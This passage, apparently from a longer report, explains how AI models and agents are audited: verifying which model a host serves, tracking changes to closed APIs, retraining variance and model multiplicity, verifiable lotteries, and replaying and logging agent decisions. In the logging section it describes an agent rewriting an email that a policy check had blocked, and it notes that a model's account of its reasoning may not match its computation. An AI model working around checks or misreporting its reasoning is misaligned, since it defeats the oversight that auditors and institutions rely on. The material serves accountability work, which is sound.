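| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 1.2 | 2.55 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
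| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The trusted copy looks up the order. If the host's model escalated the case, the penalty is 0.05, which rounding could easily explain. If it denied the request, the penalty is 3.3, which is far more suspicious. The auditor averages the penalties over many tokens and compares that average with the one for honest runs.

More than 98 per cent of tokens match when the host is honest, so there is little noise that could mask a change. The next table shows how well the method worked on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from an altered set-up looks more suspicious than one from an honest set-up. A figure of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The "cache" is the model's store of intermediate results.

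| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The honest runs in this table came from more than one type of chip. When the auditor's chip and software matched the host's, a few thousand tokens were enough to catch even the small change in temperature. Karvonen and colleagues also describe a version in which the host sends compressed internal numbers, as in TOPLOC. This version detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens, but it can't check the sampling.

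An auditor still has to decide which differences count as honest. One widely used program, running the unaltered Qwen model, produced deviations about as large as those from an 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main honest group, but another auditor could reasonably have included it and would then have found the 8-bit cache harder to detect.

They also tried the method on five commercial hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their deviation.

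The main obstacle is access. Both DiFR methods require the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model. Checking ordinary sampled answers also requires a seed and a known sampling procedure. Without a seed, an auditor can test at temperature zero, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the five hosts, but a dishonest host could use the real model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for all others.

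Hardware could help with closed models. Cai and colleagues describe trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can verify the code and weights they run. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced throughput by about 3 per cent. But the auditor has to trust the chip's maker, and the provider has to agree to take part. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) builds zero-knowledge proofs into an auditing framework. These proofs can show that an approved model produced an output without revealing its weights, but they have been extremely slow for large language models.

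### Watching a closed model for changes

An outsider can still compare a closed model's outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send an endpoint the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate because of rounding, so the researchers average several replies from each date and compare the averages with a permutation test. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

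The test was cheap enough to run every hour on 189 endpoints for more than four months, and it found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. It can't distinguish a new model from a new chip, so some of these changes may have been harmless. It also requires the probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, supplied them.

A newer method from some of the same researchers requires only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. The near-ties that make answers hard to repeat are useful here, because at a low temperature they magnify tiny changes. For two tokens whose scores differ by d, the probability of the higher-scoring one is:

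p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

Suppose the tokens are tied, each with a probability of 50 per cent, and an update moves their scores apart by 0.01. At T = 1 the favoured token's probability rises to only 50.25 per cent, and detecting that change would take well over 100,000 requests. At T = 0.001 it rises above 99.99 per cent, and a handful of requests is enough to detect the change.

The researchers found suitable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tried. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests, but it depends on a low temperature, and eight of the fourteen deployments in Suzuki's same-answer test rejected a temperature of zero.

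### What a model's name guarantees

Auditors usually identify a closed model by whatever name or code the provider supplies. These identifiers differ in how much they fix.

| Identifier | What it tells the auditor | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Alias (a short name without a date) | Which product answered | The version behind the name |
| Dated version | Which version the provider says it serves | Software, chips, number format and hidden instructions |
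| System fingerprint (a code returned with some replies) | Whether the provider has recorded a change in its set-up | Anything the provider doesn't record |
| Hash of downloaded weights | Exactly which file the auditor tested | What a host runs under the same name |

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) shows how to report results obtained through an alias. The researchers accessed Claude Opus 5.5 through its undated name on 2 November 2026 and state that their results describe the model as Anthropic served it that day.

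Naming a dated version helps, but the same weights can behave differently if the software around them is faulty. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the bugs. At the peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues report that one bug stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. Three times that year, staff or a faulty update changed the hidden instructions given to Grok on the social network X. Neither a model's name nor a hash of its weights would have revealed such a change.

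A system fingerprint can reveal more because it refers to the provider's whole set-up. If the fingerprint changes, the auditor should repeat the tests. If it stays the same, the auditor must still trust the provider that nothing relevant has changed, and the answers may vary anyway because of batching.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) proposes stable identifiers that cover both a model and its configuration. Two parties could compare them to check whether they used the same system, for example when one company reaches an OpenAI model directly and another through Microsoft's Azure. Without such identifiers, a regulator who has certified a model must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or accept that any later answer may come from an uncertified system. The scheme would still need a way to check that providers use the identifiers honestly.

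When a provider withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer check the findings of earlier audits, though those findings may still be true of that model. The old name may keep working, as it did when Google's Gemini API began answering requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash with that model's successor. Anyone who has kept a copy of an open model's weights can run it again.

An auditor of a closed model can prepare for its replacement by saving the prompts, a large sample of answers and, where available, the token probabilities. A later auditor can then test whether the new model behaves differently on the same prompts. But nobody can do a new test on the old model, for instance to check whether it treated some postcodes worse than others, unless the provider has kept the weights and is willing to run them.

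## Training the same model twice and getting different decisions

If a company deletes a model's weights and trains the model again on the same data, the new version will probably be about as accurate as the old one, but it is likely to decide some individual cases differently. Researchers use the term model multiplicity when several models are about equally accurate but disagree about particular people. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) measured it in predictions of whether a defendant will be arrested again, which can lead to that person being detained.

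### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues start from a baseline model, the one a court would normally deploy, and an error tolerance, such as one percentage point. Any model of the same type counts as a competing model if its error rate exceeds the baseline's by no more than the tolerance. They then define two measures:

Ambiguity = share of people about whom at least one competing model contradicts the baseline

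Discrepancy = largest share of people about whom any single competing model contradicts the baseline

Suppose a court has records of ten past defendants and three models, each wrong about three of them.

| Person | Arrested again? | Model A (baseline) | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | No |
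| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 to 10 | Varies | All correct | All correct | All correct |

B's predictions differ from A's for persons 1 and 4, and C's differ from A's for persons 2 and 5. The choice of model therefore changes the prediction for four of the ten people, so the ambiguity is 40 per cent. Switching from A to either B or C changes only two predictions, so the discrepancy is 20 per cent. Person 3 counts towards neither measure because all three models make the same wrong prediction. The discrepancy also depends on which model is the baseline. If the court had deployed B, the discrepancy would be 40 per cent, because C's predictions differ from B's for four people.

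One of the real datasets Marx and colleagues used contained records of 5,380 people that ProPublica had gathered for its audit of COMPAS. They built their own simple models rather than testing COMPAS itself. These models give a defendant points for facts such as age and number of earlier offences, and predict a new arrest if the total is high enough. The best model was wrong for 32.7 per cent of people, in data balanced so that guessing would be wrong for about half. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the ambiguity was 44 per cent and the discrepancy 17 per cent. Across eight American datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. In the dataset on arrests for violent crime, competing models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9 per cent of Black defendants and 37.2 per cent of white defendants.

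The reasons behind the models' predictions also differed. For one defendant, the baseline predicted a new arrest and a model with the same error rate predicted none. Being 25 or younger added 0.5 points in the baseline and 10.3 in the other model. An explanation of how much youth counts against a defendant would therefore depend on which model the court had picked.

The 44 per cent is a worst case, because Marx and colleagues used an optimisation program to search every model of this type for ones that contradict the baseline. When they instead trained 1,100 models with standard software, varying only the software's settings, ambiguity was 10 per cent and discrepancy was 7 per cent. So an auditor who retrains a model a few times and sees little disagreement can't conclude that few people are affected.

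Accuracy limits how large the discrepancy can be. When two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, exactly one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree more often than they err between them:

discrepancy ≤ 2 × baseline error rate + tolerance

With a baseline error of 1 per cent and a tolerance of one percentage point, switching models could change at most 3 per cent of predictions. With the error rate in the ProPublica data, the limit is 66 per cent, which hardly restricts anything.

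### Why training has many end points

A training program usually starts a neural network with random weights. It then shows the network a small batch of examples, measures its errors and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them, repeating these steps thousands of times. Chance also affects the order of the examples and any random changes to them, such as flipping a photograph. Many programs also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on a few connections. Finally, the computer may add numbers in a different order on each run, which can change how the results are rounded.

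Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, separated the sources of nondeterminism in training. For each source, they trained a network 100 times to sort small photographs into ten categories, varying that source and holding the rest fixed. The networks were right about 90 per cent of the time.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Pictures on which two networks disagreed |
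|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the pictures | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Accuracy barely changed between training runs, but two networks disagreed on more than 10% of images. The results were almost the same regardless of which sources of randomness varied, or how many.

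To find out why, Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the two networks' accuracies were more than ten points apart after three passes through the data, although both ended close to 90 per cent. Over many runs, this change produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources of variation combined. Each adjustment in training depends on the weights left by the previous one, so a small difference grows. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) repeated the experiment with much shorter training and found disagreement on 7.0 to 7.5 per cent of predictions. With every seed fixed, its runs produced the same network each time.

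Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues found much the same in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, using ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. Two networks disagreed on 14.68 per cent of test pictures when only the arithmetic varied, and on 14.89 per cent when only the deliberate randomness varied. Fixing the seeds without controlling the arithmetic therefore does little to reduce disagreement.

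Results for small groups varied more between runs, which an overall accuracy figure would not show. In one test, the network had to recognise a trait in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the pictures, or 0.8 per cent, showed a man with that trait. The share of these men whom the network missed varied 4.6 times as much between runs as the share missed across the whole dataset.

Randomness in training only partly explains multiplicity. Summers and Dinneen note that a linear model, trained in the usual way, ends up in nearly the same place even after a change to its starting weights. Marx and colleagues used linear models and still found many competing ones, because facts such as age and past offences don't settle who will be arrested again, and many ways of weighing them fit the records about equally well. A fixed seed makes the training program return the same model each time,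 but the competing models still exist.

### Equal on the test, different in use

Models that perform equally well on ordinary test data can behave very differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which is the same kind of data as the training data but isn't used in training. The developer can't tell from such a test which of these models has the other properties that users need.

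*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the main experiments. The researchers trained fifty image classifiers that differed only in random seed. The classifiers scored practically the same on the standard test, but the spread in scores was far larger on blurred, pixelated or otherwise damaged pictures, on some tests by orders of magnitude. For models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing the seed made more difference when the photographs came from a type of camera that was absent from training. For models that recognise skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy for particular skin types was not.

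A hospital that has approved one of these models should therefore test any retrained version before approving it, even if the overall accuracy is the same. The tests should cover images from the hospital's own cameras and each group of patients. D'Amour and Heller recommend writing down such stress tests for any model people will use in practice.

### What newer work adds for language models

Because training is expensive, researchers seldom train a language model several times. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that this is true even of fine-tuning, the cheaper stage. Most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than today's leading ones.

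*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a model with 300 million weights five times under each of three conditions and compared the final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Again, either source of chance alone produced almost as much variation as both together.

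Larger models seem to vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. After an earlier phase of divergence, the larger models grew more alike again late in training, but the smallest never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which is a problem for auditors because the rare word in a letter is often the one that matters. *PolyPythias* (2025) studied fifty training runs of models with 14 to 410 million weights and found mostly consistent behaviour, with a few outlier runs. A developer who can afford only one run has no direct way to tell whether it is an outlier.

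Fine-tuning can produce much larger disagreements. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks. Two versions agreed about 98 per cent of the time on whether a film review was positive, but only 68 per cent of the time when choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event. The second task offers two options, so random guesses would agree half the time.

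To compare two training methods, researchers need to know how much results vary when the method stays the same. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers who had been reporting that one method beat another reran a single method with only the seed changed. The spread between runs was roughly twice the sampling error usually quoted, and some of the reported differences were too small to mean anything. Larger effects can hold up across seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which used a model with 3 billion weights, the effect on every category of task went in the same direction under all three seeds.

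### What exact retraining requires

To get identical weights, a developer needs the same data in the same order, the same code and library versions, and the same random draws. The computer must also add numbers in the same order, which usually requires the same type of chip. A seed fixes only the random draws, and only within one program. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* cites a comparison in which one algorithm with fixed seeds performed differently in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two programs for training neural networks.

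Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models* that exact retraining is possible, at least for small models. In their worked example, they first trained a network twice to read handwritten digits, without special precautions. The two versions scored 99.16 and 98.64 per cent and disagreed on 48 of 2,500 test images. They then used a method called record-and-replay. Their software saved all the random bytes that the training program requested from the operating system during the first run, then supplied the same bytes during the second.

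That controlled the deliberate randomness. To make the arithmetic repeatable, they replaced library routines whose order of addition could change (including one that used atomic adds) with versions that add in a fixed order. With both measures in place, every prediction matched, as did the record of errors during training.

The method reproduced six open-source models and a commercial one that Huawei uses to forecast energy consumption. The saved random bytes took up 13 to 38 kilobytes per model. Training took 24 to 114 per cent longer, almost entirely because of the replaced routines. The slowdown varies widely. Zhuang and colleagues measured a 1 per cent increase in training time for one network, while another, on an older chip, took more than seven times as long.

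Huawei's engineers had been reluctant to set seeds in advance because they wanted randomness to expose faults during testing and feared that an unlucky seed would give a poor model. Recording lets them keep the randomness in the first run and still repeat that run later. But with some software versions, loading a library called Keras directly, rather than through TensorFlow, changed the results even after the researchers had controlled everything else that they knew of. Their largest model was 279 megabytes, far smaller than a modern language model. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025) reports that problems persisted in training larger models for analysing tissue samples, although the team had documented its hardware, software and data preparation.

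Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, wants developers to borrow a practice from free software known as reproducible builds. Anyone who starts from the published source code and tools must be able to produce exactly the same program, bit for bit, and so confirm that nobody slipped something extra into the official copy. For an AI model, Hatta's requirements include:

- a complete, machine-readable list of inputs, with the exact training data, code, settings, starting weights or seed, software and hardware;
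- a deterministic training process or, where that is impracticable, a stated numerical tolerance and a statistical test for meeting it;
- independent organisations that retrain models, or at least rerun them, and publish hashes of the results.

For systems that modify themselves, Hatta also requires a signed log of every change and that the systems stay reproducible as they change. He regards the second requirement as an open research problem.

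The first requirement goes well beyond the current Open Source AI Definition, which asks for enough information about the data to build a "substantially equivalent" system. An exact rebuild, unlike an equivalent system, can show whether a developer secretly added documents that plant a backdoor, provided the published list leaves them out. Hatta concedes that retraining a model with a trillion weights is too expensive to demand of most developers at 2026 prices. He would start with small specialised models and let checkers rebuild samples of a longer training run.

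### Is "the model says so" a good reason?

Model A predicted that person 2 in the ten-person example would be arrested again. If a judge keeps person 2 in jail because of that prediction, person 2 can object that model C is just as accurate and predicted the opposite. The court trusts A because it is accurate, but that is no reason to prefer it to C. The outcome may have depended on a random seed, which has nothing to do with person 2. A refused loan applicant can make the same objection to a lender that owes them reasons.

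Exact retraining doesn't resolve this objection, because it would reproduce model A and its prediction, and C would be as accurate as before.

The argument that any rule treats borderline cases somewhat arbitrarily is a reasonable defence of the model when 4 per cent of people are affected, as in the best of the eight datasets. Some candidates who fail an exam would have passed another of equal quality, and few people think this makes exams unfair. The argument is much weaker at 44 per cent, because nearly half of all defendants can't be borderline cases in any ordinary sense.

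Marx and colleagues recommend that developers report ambiguity and discrepancy along with the error rate, and that the people affected have a say in the choice of model. Developers who choose openly can base the choice on a stated goal, such as similar accuracy for Black and white defendants. But when the researchers applied that criterion to the ProPublica data, 102 competing models were still within one percentage point of the best. Picking the run with the highest test score isn't much better. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* found that networks with noticeably different test scores would perform almost equally well on the wider population of pictures from which the test set came, so the top scorer had mostly been lucky with the test.

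Averaging several models makes the result depend less on one seed and can improve accuracy. When Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of two networks, accuracy rose by about 1.8 percentage points. In the ten-person example, a majority vote gives the same predictions as model A, and two of the three models decide against person 2. The judge can say that most of the models agreed, which is a better reason than before, but somebody still chose which models to include. A vote among a hundred networks is also harder to explain than a single list of points.

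A court could instead leave the disputed cases to a human who doesn't see a prediction. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which extends the two measures to risk scores, points out that the ambiguity is then the share of cases without a prediction. That would be 44 per cent of cases in the ProPublica data, and it would include almost three-quarters of Black defendants in the violent-crime data. Whether these defendants would be better off depends on the judges, who also differ from one another. The court could also learn that the model is usable in so few cases that it is hardly worth having.

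Marx and colleagues also suggest giving people the favourable prediction when models conflict. In the example, this rule would clear person 2 and still make three mistakes in ten. In all three, it would wrongly predict that someone would stay out of trouble, whereas model A makes two mistakes of that kind and one false alarm. The court would have to decide which kind of mistake is worse, because accuracy counts both equally.

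### When frozen weights are enough

Most audits don't need replicable training. To find out what the deployed model does, an auditor needs that model, not a second one. For the vial camera in the medicine factory, the frozen weights, the software and the type of chip are enough to rerun a decision, measure the error rate and detect a later change.

| What the auditor wants to know | What the auditor needs |
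|---|---|
| Whether the deployed model repeats its decisions and how often it errs | The frozen weights and the conditions in which they run |
| Whether the training method reliably gives acceptable models | Several models trained with different seeds |
| Whether an equally accurate model would have treated someone differently | A search among competing models |
| Whether the weights came from the declared data and code | Exact retraining, or a rebuild of part of the run |

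A company that retrains its model every month needs more than the first row, because an audit of January's weights doesn't cover February's. Before each switch, it can run both models on the same customers and count the changed decisions, in total and for each group. It should also retrain once on the old data with a new seed, for comparison. If the new seed alone changes 10 per cent of decisions, a 10 per cent change after an update is no evidence that the new data made a difference.

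## Reconstructing a decision that cannot be rerun: from a visa lottery to AI agents

An auditor can't check every decision by running the system again. A lottery should produce new winners each time, and an agent that searched the web in March will find different pages in September. In these cases, the auditor has to reconstruct the original decision from records and needs some reason to believe that nobody chose or altered them afterwards.

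### The voided visa draw of 2011

The US State Department's annual diversity visa lottery offers 50,000 visas to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. The law requires winners to be selected in random order. For the 2012 visas, the department received almost 15 million applications. Its computers should have numbered each region's applications as they arrived, shuffled the numbers and taken the winners from the top of the shuffled list. The department published the results on 1 May 2011, but blocked access four days later after complaints that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days. By then, about 22,000 winners had seen their results. The department declared the draw invalid and held another in July. Most of the winners who had sued to keep their places were not selected the second time.

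The D.C. Circuit explained the cause in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the ruling that ended their lawsuit. The department had used a new program to randomise the selection, but because of a significant error "it didn't randomize". The program took applications in the order they were stored on the hard drives, so 98 per cent of the winners had applied on the first two days. The other 2 per cent were selected because the storage software had left gaps during the early rush and later filled them with newer applications.

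The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) explains how the error got through. The department had dropped a commercial statistics program that had worked for years and asked a contractor to write a replacement. The contractor also tested the replacement, but checked only each region's limit and the total number of winners, which can both be correct even if the program never shuffles the entries.

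The lottery would probably pass a same-answer test too, since rerunning it on the same hard drives should pick the same winners. A better test would have been to run the draw twice with fresh random numbers and see whether the winners changed.

A lottery program that does shuffle can be impossible to check by rerunning it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) note in *Accountable Algorithms* that the department's software apparently takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners and nobody could confirm the first result. Publishing the code wouldn't help, because the program could have produced almost any list of winners. A corrupt official could repeat the draw until a friend won, and a computer can run thousands of draws in minutes.

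### A draw that nobody can steer

Kroll and colleagues propose a random draw that anyone can check afterwards. It relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The department computes a short code from a file and publishes the code, but keeps the file private. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the code, and the department can't later produce a different file that matches it. When the department later releases the file with an opening key, anyone can repeat the computation and check that the result matches the published code.

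Here is a small version with two visas and six applicants, A to F.

1. The department publishes commitments to its program and to a secret number from 0 to 99. The secret is 58.
2. Applications close, and the department publishes a commitment to the list of applicants in order.
3. At a public ceremony, someone draws a ball from a drum of 100, numbered 0 to 99. It is 67.
4. The program adds 58 and 67 and keeps the last two digits of the total, 125. The seed is 25.
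5. To get A's score, the program multiplies the seed by 21, adds 17 and keeps the last two digits. That makes 542, so A scores 42. It repeats the calculation on 42 to get B's score, and so on down the list. The scores are 42, 99, 96, 33, 10 and 27. The two lowest win, so E and F get the visas.
6. The department reveals the secret number, the program, the list and the opening keys. Anyone can check them against the commitments and rerun the draw.

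Suppose an official wanted A to win and could replace 58 with 56 after seeing the ball. The seed would be 23, the scores would be 0, 17, 74, 71, 8 and 85, and the visas would go to A and E. The commitment to the secret number prevents this. Swapping A and F on the list would also make A win, so the department must finalize the list before the ceremony.

Using two numbers protects against cheating by either the department or someone who rigs the drum. If the ball is fair, all 100 seeds are equally likely, whatever secret the department chose. If someone has rigged the drum, for example by chilling one ball and feeling for it, they still can't pick the winner without knowing the secret. A real draw would use far longer numbers and a cryptographic generator, because the generator above is easy to predict.

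After seeing the 67, the department could still work out that its favourite had lost and claim to have mislaid the file containing the secret. Everyone would know that something had gone wrong, but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could punish the department and assume the worst about the missing file. The department could also rely less on its own random numbers by taking others from independent organisations or from the applicants.

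Auditors can therefore check a random decision if somebody recorded the random values and nobody could have chosen them afterwards. A record alone isn't enough. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the computer that made the draws and used information from it to buy winning tickets. An accurate record of the numbers drawn would not have exposed that fraud.

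### Checking the result without naming the applicants

In the real lottery, the department can't publish the list because applicants want privacy and winners may face reprisals at home from people who assume the visa was a reward for secretly helping the United States. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The department would publish commitments to the program, the inputs and the result, along with a proof that running the program on those inputs gives that result.

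Scaramuzza and colleagues describe how such proofs work. Software rewrites the program as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. The department then proves that it knows some secret data w for which

C(x, w) = y

where C is the circuit, x is the public input and y is the public output. In the lottery, w would include the secret number and the applicants' details, x would include the number on the ball, and y would be the result to which the department has committed. The proof encodes the whole calculation as a polynomial, and the person checking it needs to evaluate only a few points. An error anywhere in the calculation would almost certainly show up at those points.

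Such proofs would also prevent a company from showing auditors one program and using another on the public, because it would have to prove every decision against the same published commitment. Scaramuzza and colleagues illustrate this trick with Volkswagen, whose cars ran their engines differently during emissions tests.

But the proof covers only the calculation. The department could add invented applicants to the list and give their visas to friends, and Kroll and colleagues admit that ruling this out is technically difficult. A proof also wouldn't have prevented the 2011 failure, because it would have correctly confirmed that the committed program picked the winners, even though that program didn't shuffle. Kroll and colleagues therefore want an oversight body to check that the code does what the law requires.

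### Four targets for an agent's decision

Anyone who has the list and the seed can repeat a lottery, but an agent's decision depends on much more. Suppose a bank's agent retrieves an applicant's credit file, searches for news about the applicant's employer, asks a second agent to assess the risk, and refuses the loan. When an examiner asks about the refusal six months later, the credit file has changed, the news page is gone, and the provider has updated the model.

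Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, a paper on agents in finance, separates four things that "reproducible" could mean here:

- Current outcome: today's system makes the same decision every time it sees the case.
- Historical outcome: today's system makes the decision that the bank recorded at the time.
- Material process: the system goes through the same relevant steps, such as using the same income figure and the same lending limit, even if the wording differs.
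- Exact trace: every word of the record is the same, including the messages between agents.

Han's formula for current outcome reproducibility is:

R_O = (1/|C|) Σ_c (1/K) max_ℓ Σ_k 1[y_c,k = ℓ]

This is the share of runs that match the most common answer, the same measure used in a same-answer test, written in different notation. C is the set of cases, K is the number of runs per case, y_c,k is the decision on case c in run k, and the maximum picks out the most common decision.

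Suppose the bank runs three old applications through its current agent five times each. "Refer" means the agent passes the case to a human.

| Applicant | Decision in March | Five runs in September | Share matching the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | Refer 5 times | 5/5 |
| 2 | Approve | Approve 4 times, refer once | 4/5 |
| 3 | Deny | Deny 3 times, refer twice | 3/5 |

R_O = (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8

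For the historical outcome, the bank compares the most common September decision for each applicant with the March decision. They match for applicants 2 and 3, so the score is 2/3. The agent fails to recover only the decision for applicant 1, the applicant it is most consistent about.

Neither score shows how the agent reached its decisions. Two runs could produce the same outcome through different material processes. For example, the agent might approve applicant 2's loan in one run after reading the income as 41,000, and in another after reading it as 14,000 but accepting a guarantor.

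### What happened when Han ran the tests

A system can become unable to reproduce its past decisions even without randomness or agents. Han trained a simple credit model on 5,808 real records, then retrained it on 7,745 without changing the code or the thresholds. The two versions ranked applicants almost equally well, and each always gave the same application the same score. But they disagreed on 23 of 1,937 new applications, and all 23 were close to a threshold. The policy denied any application that scored 0.55 or more. The old version scored application 2270 at 0.5580 and denied it, while the new one scored it at 0.5488 and referred it to a human.

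A bank that had kept only the new version could not reproduce that refusal, and an explanation based on the new version would describe a decision the bank never made. With the old version, Han could reproduce the refusal and test the reasons for it. Changing any one of three facts about the applicant turned the refusal into a referral, as the stated reasons implied it would.

With a hosted model, the provider decides when this happens. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The first two releases agreed on every case, but agreement with the first then fell to 29 of 32. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy", and the fourth release changed different cases from the third. Some of the new decisions may have been better, but an examiner still can't use them to find out what the earlier release did.

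In mortgage filings from six large American states, two systems handled between 78 and 90 per cent of automated credit decisions each year from 2019 to 2023. Han suggests that one update to a shared system could stop many lenders at once from reproducing old decisions, although the filings don't show whether lenders keep the old versions.

The arrangement of the agents also mattered. With the temperature at zero, a single agent and a team of ten, both built on the same small Llama model, each gave a consistent decision on every case, but the two set-ups agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A bank that adds a reviewing agent therefore changes its lending policy, even if the model and the written rules stay the same.

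Larger teams sometimes looked more consistent because they gave every case the same answer. With sampling on, R_O fell from 0.91 for one agent to 0.75 for five, then rose to 0.88 for forty. At that size, the system escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, including some that a single agent had cleared. In a further test on 32 real loan applications, a single call to the same small model at temperature zero produced identical records on every run and a perfect score, but it approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the older credit model had refused.

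Han therefore also reports verdict differentiation, which is 0 if a system gives every case of one type the same decision and 1 if it spreads the cases evenly over the possible decisions. This catches the model that approves everybody, but a high value doesn't mean the decisions are good, because a system that assigned each applicant a fixed decision at random would also score high. An auditor would learn more by including some cases with known correct answers. Han's agent experiments are small and mostly use models with 3 or 8 billion weights, so they don't show how often a leading model would behave like this.

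### What the audit record must contain

If the bank has kept the agent's inputs, an auditor can replay the decision. Whenever the agent requests a web page or a credit file, the auditor supplies the stored response. Using stored responses also prevents the replay from sending a second email or making a second payment. If the agent requests something that isn't in the record, the replay can't continue faithfully, but the auditor has found the step where the two runs diverged.

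Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a record needs beyond the material for a replay. An auditor has to establish what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the record is trustworthy. For the refused loan, that and Han's list of evidence come to roughly this:

| What the bank stores | What an auditor can't establish without it |
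|---|---|
| The model (or its exact version), instructions, temperature and seed | Whether this system would have made this decision |
| Each tool call, with the full request and response | What the agent knew about the applicant |
| Messages between agents | Where a wrong figure entered or a relevant one disappeared |
| Failed attempts, retries and human approvals | Whether the agent worked around a refusal |
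| The lending rules and thresholds in force that day | Whether the decision complied with them |
| Who gave each task to whom | Which person, agent or supplier was responsible |

Even a long log can omit the details that matter. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that sends a customer's information to the wrong person. The log records a database query and an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent rewrote it, or that a human approved the second version. Without those entries, nobody can tell whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get around the check.

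They also point out that the log's format determines whether an auditor can check if the agent followed a rule. If a human must approve every payment but the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the agent complied, even with a million entries. Before deploying the agent, the bank should therefore make sure that the log has a field for every fact its rules depend on. The bank can also store the agent's written reasons, but a model's account of its reasoning may not match what it computed.

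If the bank rents the model and so can't store its weights, Han advises giving the agent less authority or running a model locally. Full records can also conflict with privacy law, which requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not resolve it.

### How to detect a changed record

A company facing a lawsuit has a motive to edit its logs. Nian and colleagues grade protection against such edits from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but their contents are not linked.

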